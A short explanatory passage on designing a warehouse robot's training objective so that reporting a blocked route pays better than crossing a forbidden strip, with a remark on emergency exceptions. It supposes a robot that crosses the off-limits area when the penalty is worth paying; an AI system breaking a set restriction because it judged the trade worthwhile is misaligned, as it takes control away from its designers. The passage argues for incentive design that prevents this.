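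The training objective has to make reporting the problem more attractive than crossing the strip. Suppose the designers enforced the ban only with a 50-step penalty, so that the total penalty for crossing is 60 steps, including the risk of a collision. A robot that expects the crates to stay for more than 48 steps, and then needs 12 more for the detour, does better by crossing. If it can instead report the problem and end the run with a 30-step penalty, reporting is better than crossing however long the crates stay. The designers should also make the strip off limits outright, but a robot that can end the run with a small penalty has less reason to test that restriction.

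In some conflicts, the robot has no time to ask what to do. If a forklift reverses towards it and the strip is the only way out, a rule never to enter the strip would require it to stay and be hit. The designers probably didn't intend that, though they might have if people work in the strip and the robot is cheap. They should decide before the first delivery and write the answer into the rule.
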